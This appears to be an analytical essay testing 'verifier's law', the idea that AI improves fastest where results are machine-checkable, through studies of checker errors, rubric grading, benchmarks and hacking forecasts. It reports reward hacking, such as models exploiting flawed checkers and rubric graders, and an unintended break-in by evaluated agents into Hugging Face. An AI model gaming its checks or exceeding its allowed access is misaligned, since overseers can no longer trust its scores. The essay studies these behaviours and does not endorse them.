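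Some checker errors affect training less than they affect search. The checker that was wrong about half the answers it accepted has a *J* of 0.99, so by Rad and colleagues' formula it would hardly slow training. The wrong answers it accepts are scattered, so it rewards any particular mistake only one time in a hundred, while it rewards a right answer every time.

That reassurance no longer holds if the checker always accepts the same mistake. Suppose a model is learning to repair the cinema's ticket machine, and the only test buys one ticket. In 1% of attempts the model writes a correct patch, and in 2% it writes one that rejects every order except a single ticket. Both pass every time, so training encourages both. In Rad and colleagues' model, training eventually settles on whichever correct approach was most common at the start. Here the bad patch counts as correct and starts out more common,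 so training would presumably settle on it. The model's score would keep rising, but its patches would get no better at handling orders for more than one ticket.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and concludes that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model's score on a maths test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model trained on it got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% for one trained on a clean checker. In a third, a language model used as the grader gave credit for openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's answers shrank to the words "Thought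 Process:".

Random errors can be harmful. Another model in the first study collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. Errors in the answer key can also do damage when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied answer-key errors separately from faults in the checking program, which it described as often fixable by engineers. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Chinese Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

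A weak model may never find a flaw in a checker, so a checker tested before training can look safer than it is. As models improve, they get better at doing the task and also at passing the check without doing it.

### Where the law is weak

"Proportional" should mean that making a task twice as verifiable makes training twice as easy, but Wei offers no scale for either quantity and no way to combine the five properties. A quick check with many errors might be better or worse for training than a slow, accurate one. The properties can help rank tasks, with finding flaws ahead of judging reports, for example, but they don't measure the gap. Wei also predicts, more definitely, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. That prediction is hard to refute too, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem was not solvable.

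Wei's main historical evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore a selected sample with hardly any judgment-heavy tasks, and their record would look much the same if AI had advanced equally fast on every kind of work. The record shows that AI can quickly learn to solve checkable tasks, but we would need a comparison with hard-to-check tasks to know whether it learns checkable ones faster. The case for the law therefore rests mostly on the mechanisms of search and training.

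A problem can also be perfectly checkable and still be hard to train a model on. Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on verification Wei had recommended, gave the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together, but a wrong answer doesn't show how close it was, and nobody knows of a pattern that a model could gradually learn. Keles concluded that AI needs verifiable progress as well as a verifiable result. Factoring may fall outside Wei's claim because it lacks his fifth property, continuous reward. But Wei treats that property as easy to supply by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, and a model that fails every problem can't learn from the average. Still, nobody has proved that factoring has no learnable pattern, and since AI models found weaknesses in other cryptography in 2026, it would be rash to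 assume there is none.

Checking isn't always easier than solving. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. He also argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that people can reject an answer they can't check and ask for a clearer one. He added that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. Another commenter objected that confirming individual flaws never shows that none are left.

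Both sides are right about different claims. Let *P* be a program and *x* an input. A proof of vulnerability shows that

*P*(*x*) fails for some *x*,

and one example settles it. A complete patch requires that

*P*(*x*) works for every *x*,

and no number of successful examples settles that unless they cover every possible input. This explains much of the difference between the first two columns of the table. It also means that better tests can shrink the gap between finding and repairing flaws but can seldom close it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced most of the difference between their views of AI to this question, because if checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate far more work.

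Any explanation of Wei's law also has to account for how training on verdicts can work so well when each verdict contains so little information. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and Ord estimated that it learns up to about three bits from each token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on the long tasks that developers now care about, before it gets a single pass or fail. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

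Ord acknowledged that these are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. In reply, Beren (2026) used the second point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* and argued that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a verdict on a task is entirely about that task. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, and why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well even though imitation provides far more bits. Beren agreed that so few bits can only adjust a model that pre-training has already made capable.

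Ord and Beren both expect reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the tasks developers choose and little improvement elsewhere, which is the uneven growth that Wei and Karpathy describe. But Ord's argument implies that the advantage of checkable work should shrink as tasks get longer. Even if a machine can judge a month-long project in a second, an AI that practises on such projects gets only one verdict a month, unless it also gets useful feedback along the way.

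### Building checkers for new fields

Developers can also build checkers for work that never had one. One method uses a rubric, a list of specific criteria written for a single question, each with a weight. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is

weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight.

A rubric for the report on the ticket machine might give three points for saying who could trigger the flaw, two for estimating the possible loss and one for saying how many cinemas use the program. A report that meets only the first and last criteria would score four out of six. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary checker is a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that training on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended questions graded by rubric worked better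 than training on either alone.

Research planning is a harder test. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) automatically extracted rubrics from published papers and trained a model to write research plans that met them. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, give or take about five points. The share of criteria the plans met rose only from 74% to 80%, and the experts tended to give credit for imperfect answers. Training on medical plans also improved plans in other fields, which suggests that such gains need not stay narrow. But nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether they would have led to better research.

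*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations from the scientific community as its success signal. It trained one model to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used that model's judgments to train another to propose ideas. Citations take years to accumulate, but old papers already have them, so training doesn't have to wait. The signal is imperfect, though, because papers also get cited for having fashionable topics or famous authors.

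The best evidence on how such training goes wrong comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. They then had three leading models from different companies review the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. On medical questions, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. One typical error was giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement.

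Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Reviewers preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The reviewers were also language models, but they agreed with human graders about as much as human graders agreed with one another. A better grader can fix mistakes in applying a rubric, but someone still has to know what the rubric should include.

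Formal proof is the most reliable of the manufactured checkers. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, so a developer could in principle prove that the ticket machine never pays out coins for any order, which no set of tests can do. The weak point is the statement to be proved, because a machine that refuses every order would also satisfy it. Keles argues that even a perfect automatic prover needs somebody to give it the right theorem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

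What counts as checkable work can therefore change. Wei observed that people can often make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI also keeps extending what people can measure, and so what they can automate. But they expect the cost of automating work to fall faster than the cost of having people check it, leaving more and more work that AI can do but nobody can afford to verify. They warn against using AI to check AI instead, because the models may share blind spots. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading models acting as judges made the same mistakes so often that their votes were worth only about two independent ones.

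## Whether checkable fields do advance faster

AI made its fastest measured progress of 2025 and 2026 on work that a machine can check, such as mathematics problems and exploit writing. But researchers have measured progress almost entirely on checkable work, so these results alone can't show that checkability caused the faster progress. In the few comparisons that cover a wider range of work, AI improved slowly at some easily checked tasks and quickly at some that rely heavily on judgment.

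Comparing fields means separating how good AI is now (its level) from how fast it is improving (its rate). Suppose AI can do 100-minute tasks in one field but only two-minute tasks in another. If the length of task it can do in the second field doubles every four months, it will reach 100 minutes in just under two years. If the doubling takes 20 months, it will need more than nine years. Verifier's law is a claim about the rate, because it concerns how easily developers can train AI, so a low level in a checkable field doesn't refute it.

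### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the broadest comparison of rates, though it is now well over a year old. It applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks, including tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, computer use and self-driving.

METR took almost all the scores from other people's published results. Many were a single percentage for a whole benchmark, which isn't enough to work out both a model's horizon and how steeply its success falls on longer tasks. METR therefore borrowed the steepness from its own software tasks, where the odds of failure were multiplied by about 1.8 each time task length doubled, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

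Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes. A model that scores 20% fails four times for each success, and the method gives it a horizon of about two minutes. A model that scores 80% gets a horizon of about 50 minutes, although the benchmark contains no task that long. If the ratio of failures to successes rose much more steeply than the method assumes, say 3.3 times with each doubling of task length, the better model's horizon would be only 22 minutes.

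The human times were often rough too. For one set of maths problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa used his own times from attempting 28 of them. For a coding benchmark, METR used a rule of thumb: 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, but METR still warned that the result from any single benchmark was noisy.

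Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year. No field was clearly slowing down.

These results can't show whether work that relies heavily on judgment improves more slowly, because the comparison included no such work. METR itself pointed out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The comparison does show that rates of improvement vary widely among checkable tasks, with doubling times ranging from about three months for a mathematics contest to about 20 months for driving.

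Games show similar variation over a longer period. Machines became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Checkability doesn't explain this gap of about two decades, because a computer can score all three games perfectly. METR attributes the gap to the far larger number of possible positions in Go and poker.

### Computer use and self-driving

Easy checking evidently does not guarantee that models perform at a high level, as computer-use tests show. In these tests, a model operates ordinary software, for example by filling in a form or changing a setting. A program can inspect the computer to see whether the model succeeded, and developers can reset the machine and try again. These conditions are nearly ideal for training, but in early 2025 computer use was still about two years behind software and mathematics.

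Models struggled with computer use partly because they clicked inaccurately. METR cites a finding by the developers of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, that more than 75% of 550 failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, which gives them a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of the screen.

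By September 2026, AI models had become much better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score gives partial credit and covers only tasks that work without an internet connection. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 92.7%, so clicking the wrong item had become a much smaller problem. Computer use therefore fits the thesis if the thesis is about how fast checkable fields improve, even though it started from a low level.

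If the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, but this doesn't test the projection, because a horizon depends on how long the tasks would take people.

Self-driving is a harder case for the thesis because its rate was low as well. METR measured Tesla's progress by the distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and a person takes over. If failures occur at random and average an hour apart, a car has a 50% chance of driving for about 42 minutes without one, so METR would count its horizon as 42 minutes. At 0.6 doublings a year, the horizon grows by about 50% in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold in the same time.

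The Tesla driving data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may use the system mainly where they trust it. Waymo, which METR thought was probably far ahead of Tesla, didn't publish the data needed for a comparison. The estimate therefore describes Tesla's system better than it describes self-driving as a whole.

Still, a disengagement is easy to record, so a lack of checking can't explain Tesla's slow progress, but the resources needed for each attempt might. Karpathy's version of the thesis allows for this, because it requires an AI to be able to practise efficiently and start again, which a car on a real road can't do. Feedback also becomes scarcer as the car improves. Driving 1,000 miles provides about 100 failures to learn from if the car fails every ten miles, but only about one if it fails every 1,000 miles. In mathematics, people can write harder problems when a model stops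 failing the old ones.

### Checkable tests in 2026

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had revised the set by then, so the two scores aren't from exactly the same test, but the revision probably explains little of such a large rise.

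The progress extended to problems without known answers. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best previous result was 240.

AI learned to solve puzzles designed to resist it almost as fast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) listed genuinely new problems among the areas where people kept a decisive advantage. Its evidence included ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, while the leading models of early 2025 scored under 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%. R&D World reported that every leading model had scored below 1% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, when it came out. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on it with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. A machine could score the answers to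 these puzzles, even though people had cited them as evidence of a lasting human strength.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) and its successor, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), allow a small comparison across kinds of work. A model that scores 80% has less room to improve than one that scores 20%, so the last column gives the share of the older model's missing points that the newer model gained.

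| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploits for known vulnerabilities) | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 73% |
| ExploitBench, vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
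| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

The score on the medical test, which a language model graded, barely moved, and that fits the thesis. But the DeepSWE score moved even less, although software is among the easiest work to check. The technical tests differ from each other by more than any difference this table could show between checkable and judged work, since only one test is clearly judged. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and nobody knows whether a perfect medical answer would score 100%.

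The two ExploitBench rows show that a saturated test can be misleading. OpenAI built the newer version because models might have seen the older vulnerabilities during training. A model with a perfect score on the older set scored 39.0% on the newer one, though the two versions may count partial progress differently. The newer set suggests less ability than the older one, but a much larger relative gain between the two models.

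### Research judgment

Models have not made the kind of progress on TASTE, which tests how well they choose between AI safety proposals, that they have made on FrontierMath. The best result in August 2026 was Claude Fable 5's 60%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has so few pairs of proposals that the newer models may not be worse judges than Fable 5, but an improvement as large as the one in mathematics would have been obvious.

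The low scores partly reflect how hard it is to determine the right answer. Baig and colleagues found that researchers initially agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in score and limiting how often each proposal could appear raised it to 77%, the figure used as the human comparison. A stricter method, which counted only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

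If two researchers agree on the better proposal 77% of the time, and they are equally accurate and err independently, each is right about 87% of the time. Even a judge who always knew the better proposal would therefore match the recorded preferences only about 87% of the time. A training signal built from those preferences would contain the same errors.

The test may also underestimate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Baig and colleagues' post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models used little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Developers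 may be able to correct this, so the scores may not stay flat.

Epoch AI tested a wider range of judgment by giving models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graders marked the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks.

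In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference matters for the thesis because a model that can't recognise better work can't improve its own by trying again. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A single round of testing also can't show how fast any of these abilities is improving.

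Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a similar split in GPT-6.2 Astra, based on early users' experience. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and it seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. If that impression is right, training against automatic graders could have worsened the model's judgment in some respects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the model as an advance in professional work. Users' complaints about one release are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason to measure judgment separately from problem-solving.

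### Judgment-heavy work that improved quickly

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, is the best counterexample to the simple claim that checkable fields advance faster. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each asking for a finished product, such as a document or a spreadsheet, that no program could simply mark. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

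Margondai and colleagues report that performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. The best 2025 model's work matched or beat the expert's on just under half of the tasks. They trust the trend more than the level of performance, partly because the graders often disagreed and OpenAI was testing its own models.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, where experts grade written proofs, is another example. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the human time limit. Skills that began in a setting with formal checking now appeared in written proofs that people graded.

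GDPval still differs from TASTE in how quickly good work can be recognized, which may matter more than whether a person or a program does the grading. An accountant can usually tell a good spreadsheet from a bad one by looking at it. Such judgments are expensive, but developers can pay for a lot of them or train a model to imitate them. A researcher choosing between two proposals has to predict the results of work that nobody has done, and it may take months or years to find out whether the prediction was right.

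On this reading, the thesis should be that AI advances faster in fields where people can recognise a good answer sooner, with automatic checking as the easiest case. That would explain the fast progress on GDPval and the lack of progress on TASTE. But two benchmarks aren't enough to establish it, particularly because companies also have much stronger commercial reasons to improve AI's work on spreadsheets than its choice of safety research.

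### Where people have built self-improving systems

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* by surveying 45 AI systems that run self-improvement loops. In such a loop, a system examines its own failures, changes its training data, tools or internal parameters, and starts the next round from the changed version. Of the 45 systems, 31 (69%) improved against a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

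They also counted loops in 22 fields and placed each field on a five-step scale according to how its results are checked. At the first step, a program runs tests or compares exact answers. The second step is simulation, the third is reproducing a published result, and the fourth is a laboratory procedure with an instrument. At the fifth, an expert applies a rubric and there is no definite right answer. Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields on the first three steps, and eight fields had no loops.

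Fields where checking was harder had fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Loops were also more common in fields where AI was already capable. In the 17 fields with a capability score, the number of loops had a correlation of −0.67 with checking difficulty after adjusting for capability, and 0.45 with capability after adjusting for checking difficulty. Only the correlation with checking difficulty was statistically significant. Tan and colleagues concluded that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement can happen.

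The 17 fields are too few to support so sharp a contrast. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.87 to −0.26 for the first correlation and from −0.06 to 0.77 for the second, so capability could plausibly matter as much as checking.

The way the census chose and classified its systems also matters:

- **Entry to the census.** A system had to report a numerical result on a named benchmark. Work in history or philosophy seldom comes with one, so this rule would have produced some of the pattern by itself.
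- **Games and simulators.** The survey of systems classes ten loops that learn from a game's or simulator's score as "open", but the scale of fields puts those environments on the second step because the score is automatic. Counting them as machine-checked would raise the share from 69% to 91%.
- **Capability scores.** For economics, health, history and philosophy, the scores come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions. For software engineering, the score comes from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, on programming tasks.

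The last problem could bias the result in either direction. A newer model would probably do better on the multiple-choice questions. Those fields would then combine high capability with almost no loops, which would strengthen the researchers' case. But answering questions about history is much easier than doing historical research. A test of actual practice might give low scores, and then low capability could explain the missing loops.

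Tan and colleagues tried to measure this gap in six fields and found scores 35 to 83 points lower on tests closer to practice. Only one comparison used the same system on both tests. That system, an agent, scored 80.3% on the easiest machine-learning tasks in a benchmark and 42.2% on the hardest. A program scored both sets of tasks, so difficulty alone could produce a gap of 38 points.

Even with perfect coding, the census would show where researchers had built loops, not how fast AI improved there. Engineering design has simulators that can check results automatically, but the census found no loop in it. The system it found in law classified criminal charges, a small part of the field with definite answers. The evidence does support a modest version of the thesis, that researchers choose fields where results are easy to check. If their effort produces progress, checkable fields will advance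 faster partly because they attract more effort.

### Other explanations for the uneven progress

General improvements in coding and reasoning could raise scores in many fields at once, whether or not those fields have good checkers. Hacking fits this explanation well, since AISI found that models were improving at it at nearly the same pace as on METR's software tasks. A model that gets better at understanding programs and carrying out long plans should improve at both.

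General improvement can also leave some fields relatively weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares what a model knows to the pillars of a bridge, with unreliable spans between them. If two spans are two and eight metres long, doubling the number of pillars cuts them to one and four metres. Every part is safer, but the long span is still four times the short one. Similarly, computer use could remain well behind software while improving just as fast.

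Gans assumes that pattern without testing it. General improvement doesn't easily explain why TASTE scores stayed flat while mathematics scores rose sharply. Even if it explains the rise in hacking ability, the general improvement may itself result from checking, because developers train models heavily on code and mathematics that machines can mark. The two explanations conflict only if hacking ability would have risen just as fast without that training.

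Data is another possible cause. Programmers have published a huge amount of code, along with its tests, errors and corrections. Recordings of people using office software are much scarcer, which could help explain why computer use started so far behind. But historians and lawyers have also published a huge amount of text, and models have learned much of its content. If data is the limit in those fields, they probably lack records of the work itself, such as the arguments a historian tried and abandoned. For code, the tests that make such records useful also make the work checkable, so the effects of data and checking are hard to separate.

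Commercial effort may explain much of the progress in professional work. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, and the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test in the professional category, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies have more reason to pay for such training than for training in philosophy. But they also prefer projects where they can tell whether their spending is producing results, so easy checking may speed up progress partly by attracting commercial effort.

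Slow physical feedback explains the cases that ease of checking alone explains worst. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Anyone can see whether a robot has put away the dishes, but each attempt takes time and may break something. Tan and colleagues make the same point about laboratories, where a failed experiment permanently uses up material. They expect self-improving systems to work in automated laboratories before less controlled settings, because a laboratory instrument can both perform an experiment and measure its result.

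These explanations can therefore be ranked only roughly. Slow physical feedback is the most convincing one for driving and robotics, where it explains differences that checkability cannot. General improvement is well supported in hacking. Data and commercial effort probably matter almost everywhere, but both tend to be greatest where checking is easy, and none of these studies separates their effects from that of easy checking.

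### The same systems on three tasks

The AI Cyber Challenge final controls for some of these explanations, because the same seven systems looked for flaws, repaired them and judged reports, using models of the same generation on the same software. General ability and the amount of code in the training data therefore can't explain why a system did better on one task than on another. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, but even the best system judged reports barely better than if it had given the same answer every time.

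The results follow the order the thesis predicts, but the systems usually had to find a flaw before they could repair it. They found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 80% of those they found. With so few flaws, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also depends on how hard each task was, and nobody knows whether a typical planted flaw was as hard to find as to fix, or how either compares with judging an alert. If the organisers had planted subtler flaws with simple repairs, the systems might have patched nearly everything they found, and repairing flaws would have seemed easier than finding them. The teams also put much less effort into judging alerts, which earned few points.

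The contest also measured how capable the systems were at one point in time, and comparing it with the 2024 semifinal doesn't clearly show whether finding or patching flaws improved faster. The share of flaws found rose by a factor of 2.3 and the share patched by a factor of 2.7, so patching seems to have improved faster. But the odds of finding a flaw rose about tenfold and the odds of patching one only about sixfold, which suggests that finding improved faster. The tests differed too much to settle the question, and even with identical tests the answer could depend on the choice of measure.

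Team Atlanta's later repair experiment comes closer to a fair comparison of rates, because the agents of 2025 and 2026 received proofs of the same 63 flaws. Measuring the percentage drop in unrepaired flaws also adjusts for how much room each measure had to improve. The number of flaws without a patch that passed the automatic checks fell from ten to about seven, or by 30%. The number without a patch that human reviewers considered correct fell from 30 to about 18, or by 40%. The newer agents had up to three attempts per flaw, and a change from ten to seven could be luck. But on these flaws, the agents improved at least as fast at the parts of repair that the tests could not check as at the parts the tests covered.

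## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

A machine can confirm most hacking results within seconds, so anyone who expected AI to improve first at work that is easy to check should have expected it to become good at hacking quickly. Most people who published forecasts in 2024 and 2025 underestimated how fast it would improve. Forecasts of actual damage have been more accurate so far, perhaps because a model can do most steps of an attack well and still be unable to complete one.

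### Forecasts and outcomes

The easiest forecasts to score concern Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, when the best Cybench score was 35%. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%. According to Epoch AI, the best score by then was 82%.

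Half of these forecasters expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not sceptics as a group. A few dozen explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI inferred from the explanations that some hadn't extended the existing trend and that many had expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. Part of the 20-point error may therefore have come from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what the technology could do.

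Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical model instead of opinions. They started from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line, so the researchers extended the line and used an S-shaped curve to turn ratings into benchmark scores:

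rating = *a* × date + *b*

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*c* × rating + *d*)</sup>)

They fitted the four constants to past results. Where the table gives two of their forecasts, the lower is for a simple agent and the higher is for the best agent software.

| Benchmark | Survey median for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 55% or 66% | 82% |
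| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 54% or 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues also expected Cybench scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They forecast 82% for around the middle of 2026, but models had reached it by the end of 2025, so hacking ability was about half a year ahead of the forecast. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was the first model to complete every task, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

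The researchers had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models. The ratings also measure how much people like a model's answers in general, so they would not reflect extra training on code and security.

Neither group systematically used checkability as a predictor. Pimpale and colleagues chose benchmarks for their easily checked solutions, so they had no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Some of the survey's highest forecasts for RE-Bench, 1.2 or more, came from people who mentioned its fast feedback, and those forecasts were slightly too high. Checkability also can't explain why the survey's forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, because a program can score all five benchmarks.

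The Metaculus question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* shows an estimate of 82.6%, which is almost exactly right. However, the estimate comes from only nine forecasters, and because it is undated, they may have made it after the scores were public.

Forecasters have underestimated AI in other fields too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed an earlier tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On three language and mathematics benchmarks, superforecasters assigned probabilities of 7% to 20% to the results AI went on to achieve, while subject experts assigned 21% to 44%. The low Cybench forecasts may therefore reflect a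 general habit of underestimating AI more than a failure to consider checkability.

Government forecasts are harder to score. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 7 May 2025, called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would have to stay involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part.

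No skilled attacker directed that break-in, so the ability seems to have arrived sooner than NCSC expected. But NCSC's forecast was about attackers, and the break-in was an accident during testing. An "unlikely" event can also still happen, and NCSC had warned that technical surprise was likely.

Forecasts of harm have fared differently. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a state-linked attack with substantial AI involvement would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 1 July 2026. The crowd gave this a 4% chance, and no such attack occurred. This result is weak evidence of the crowd's skill, since anyone who called the event improbable would have done equally well.

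Cybercrime losses will provide a better test. Losses reported to the FBI by Americans grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, when they reached nearly $21 billion. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to predict future reported losses. For 2026, the median forecast was $25 billion if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion and $70 billion. Even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth, about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031. If these experts are making the same mistake as the Cybench forecasters, reported losses will soon exceed their forecasts.

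### Five steps, with and without a person

Suppose a harmful project has five required steps. An AI succeeds at each of three checkable steps 95% of the time, and at each of two judgment-heavy steps 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project alone is

0.95<sup>3</sup> × 0.30<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.08,

or 8%. If a skilled person reliably supplies the last two steps, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%.

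Now suppose developers improve the AI's success rate on the checkable steps from 95% to 99%. Its chance of completing the project alone rises only from 7.7% to 8.7%. Improving its success rate on the judgment-heavy steps from 30% to 60% instead would raise that chance to 31%. Most benchmarks measure the checkable steps, so an impressive rise in scores can have little effect on what the AI can do by itself.

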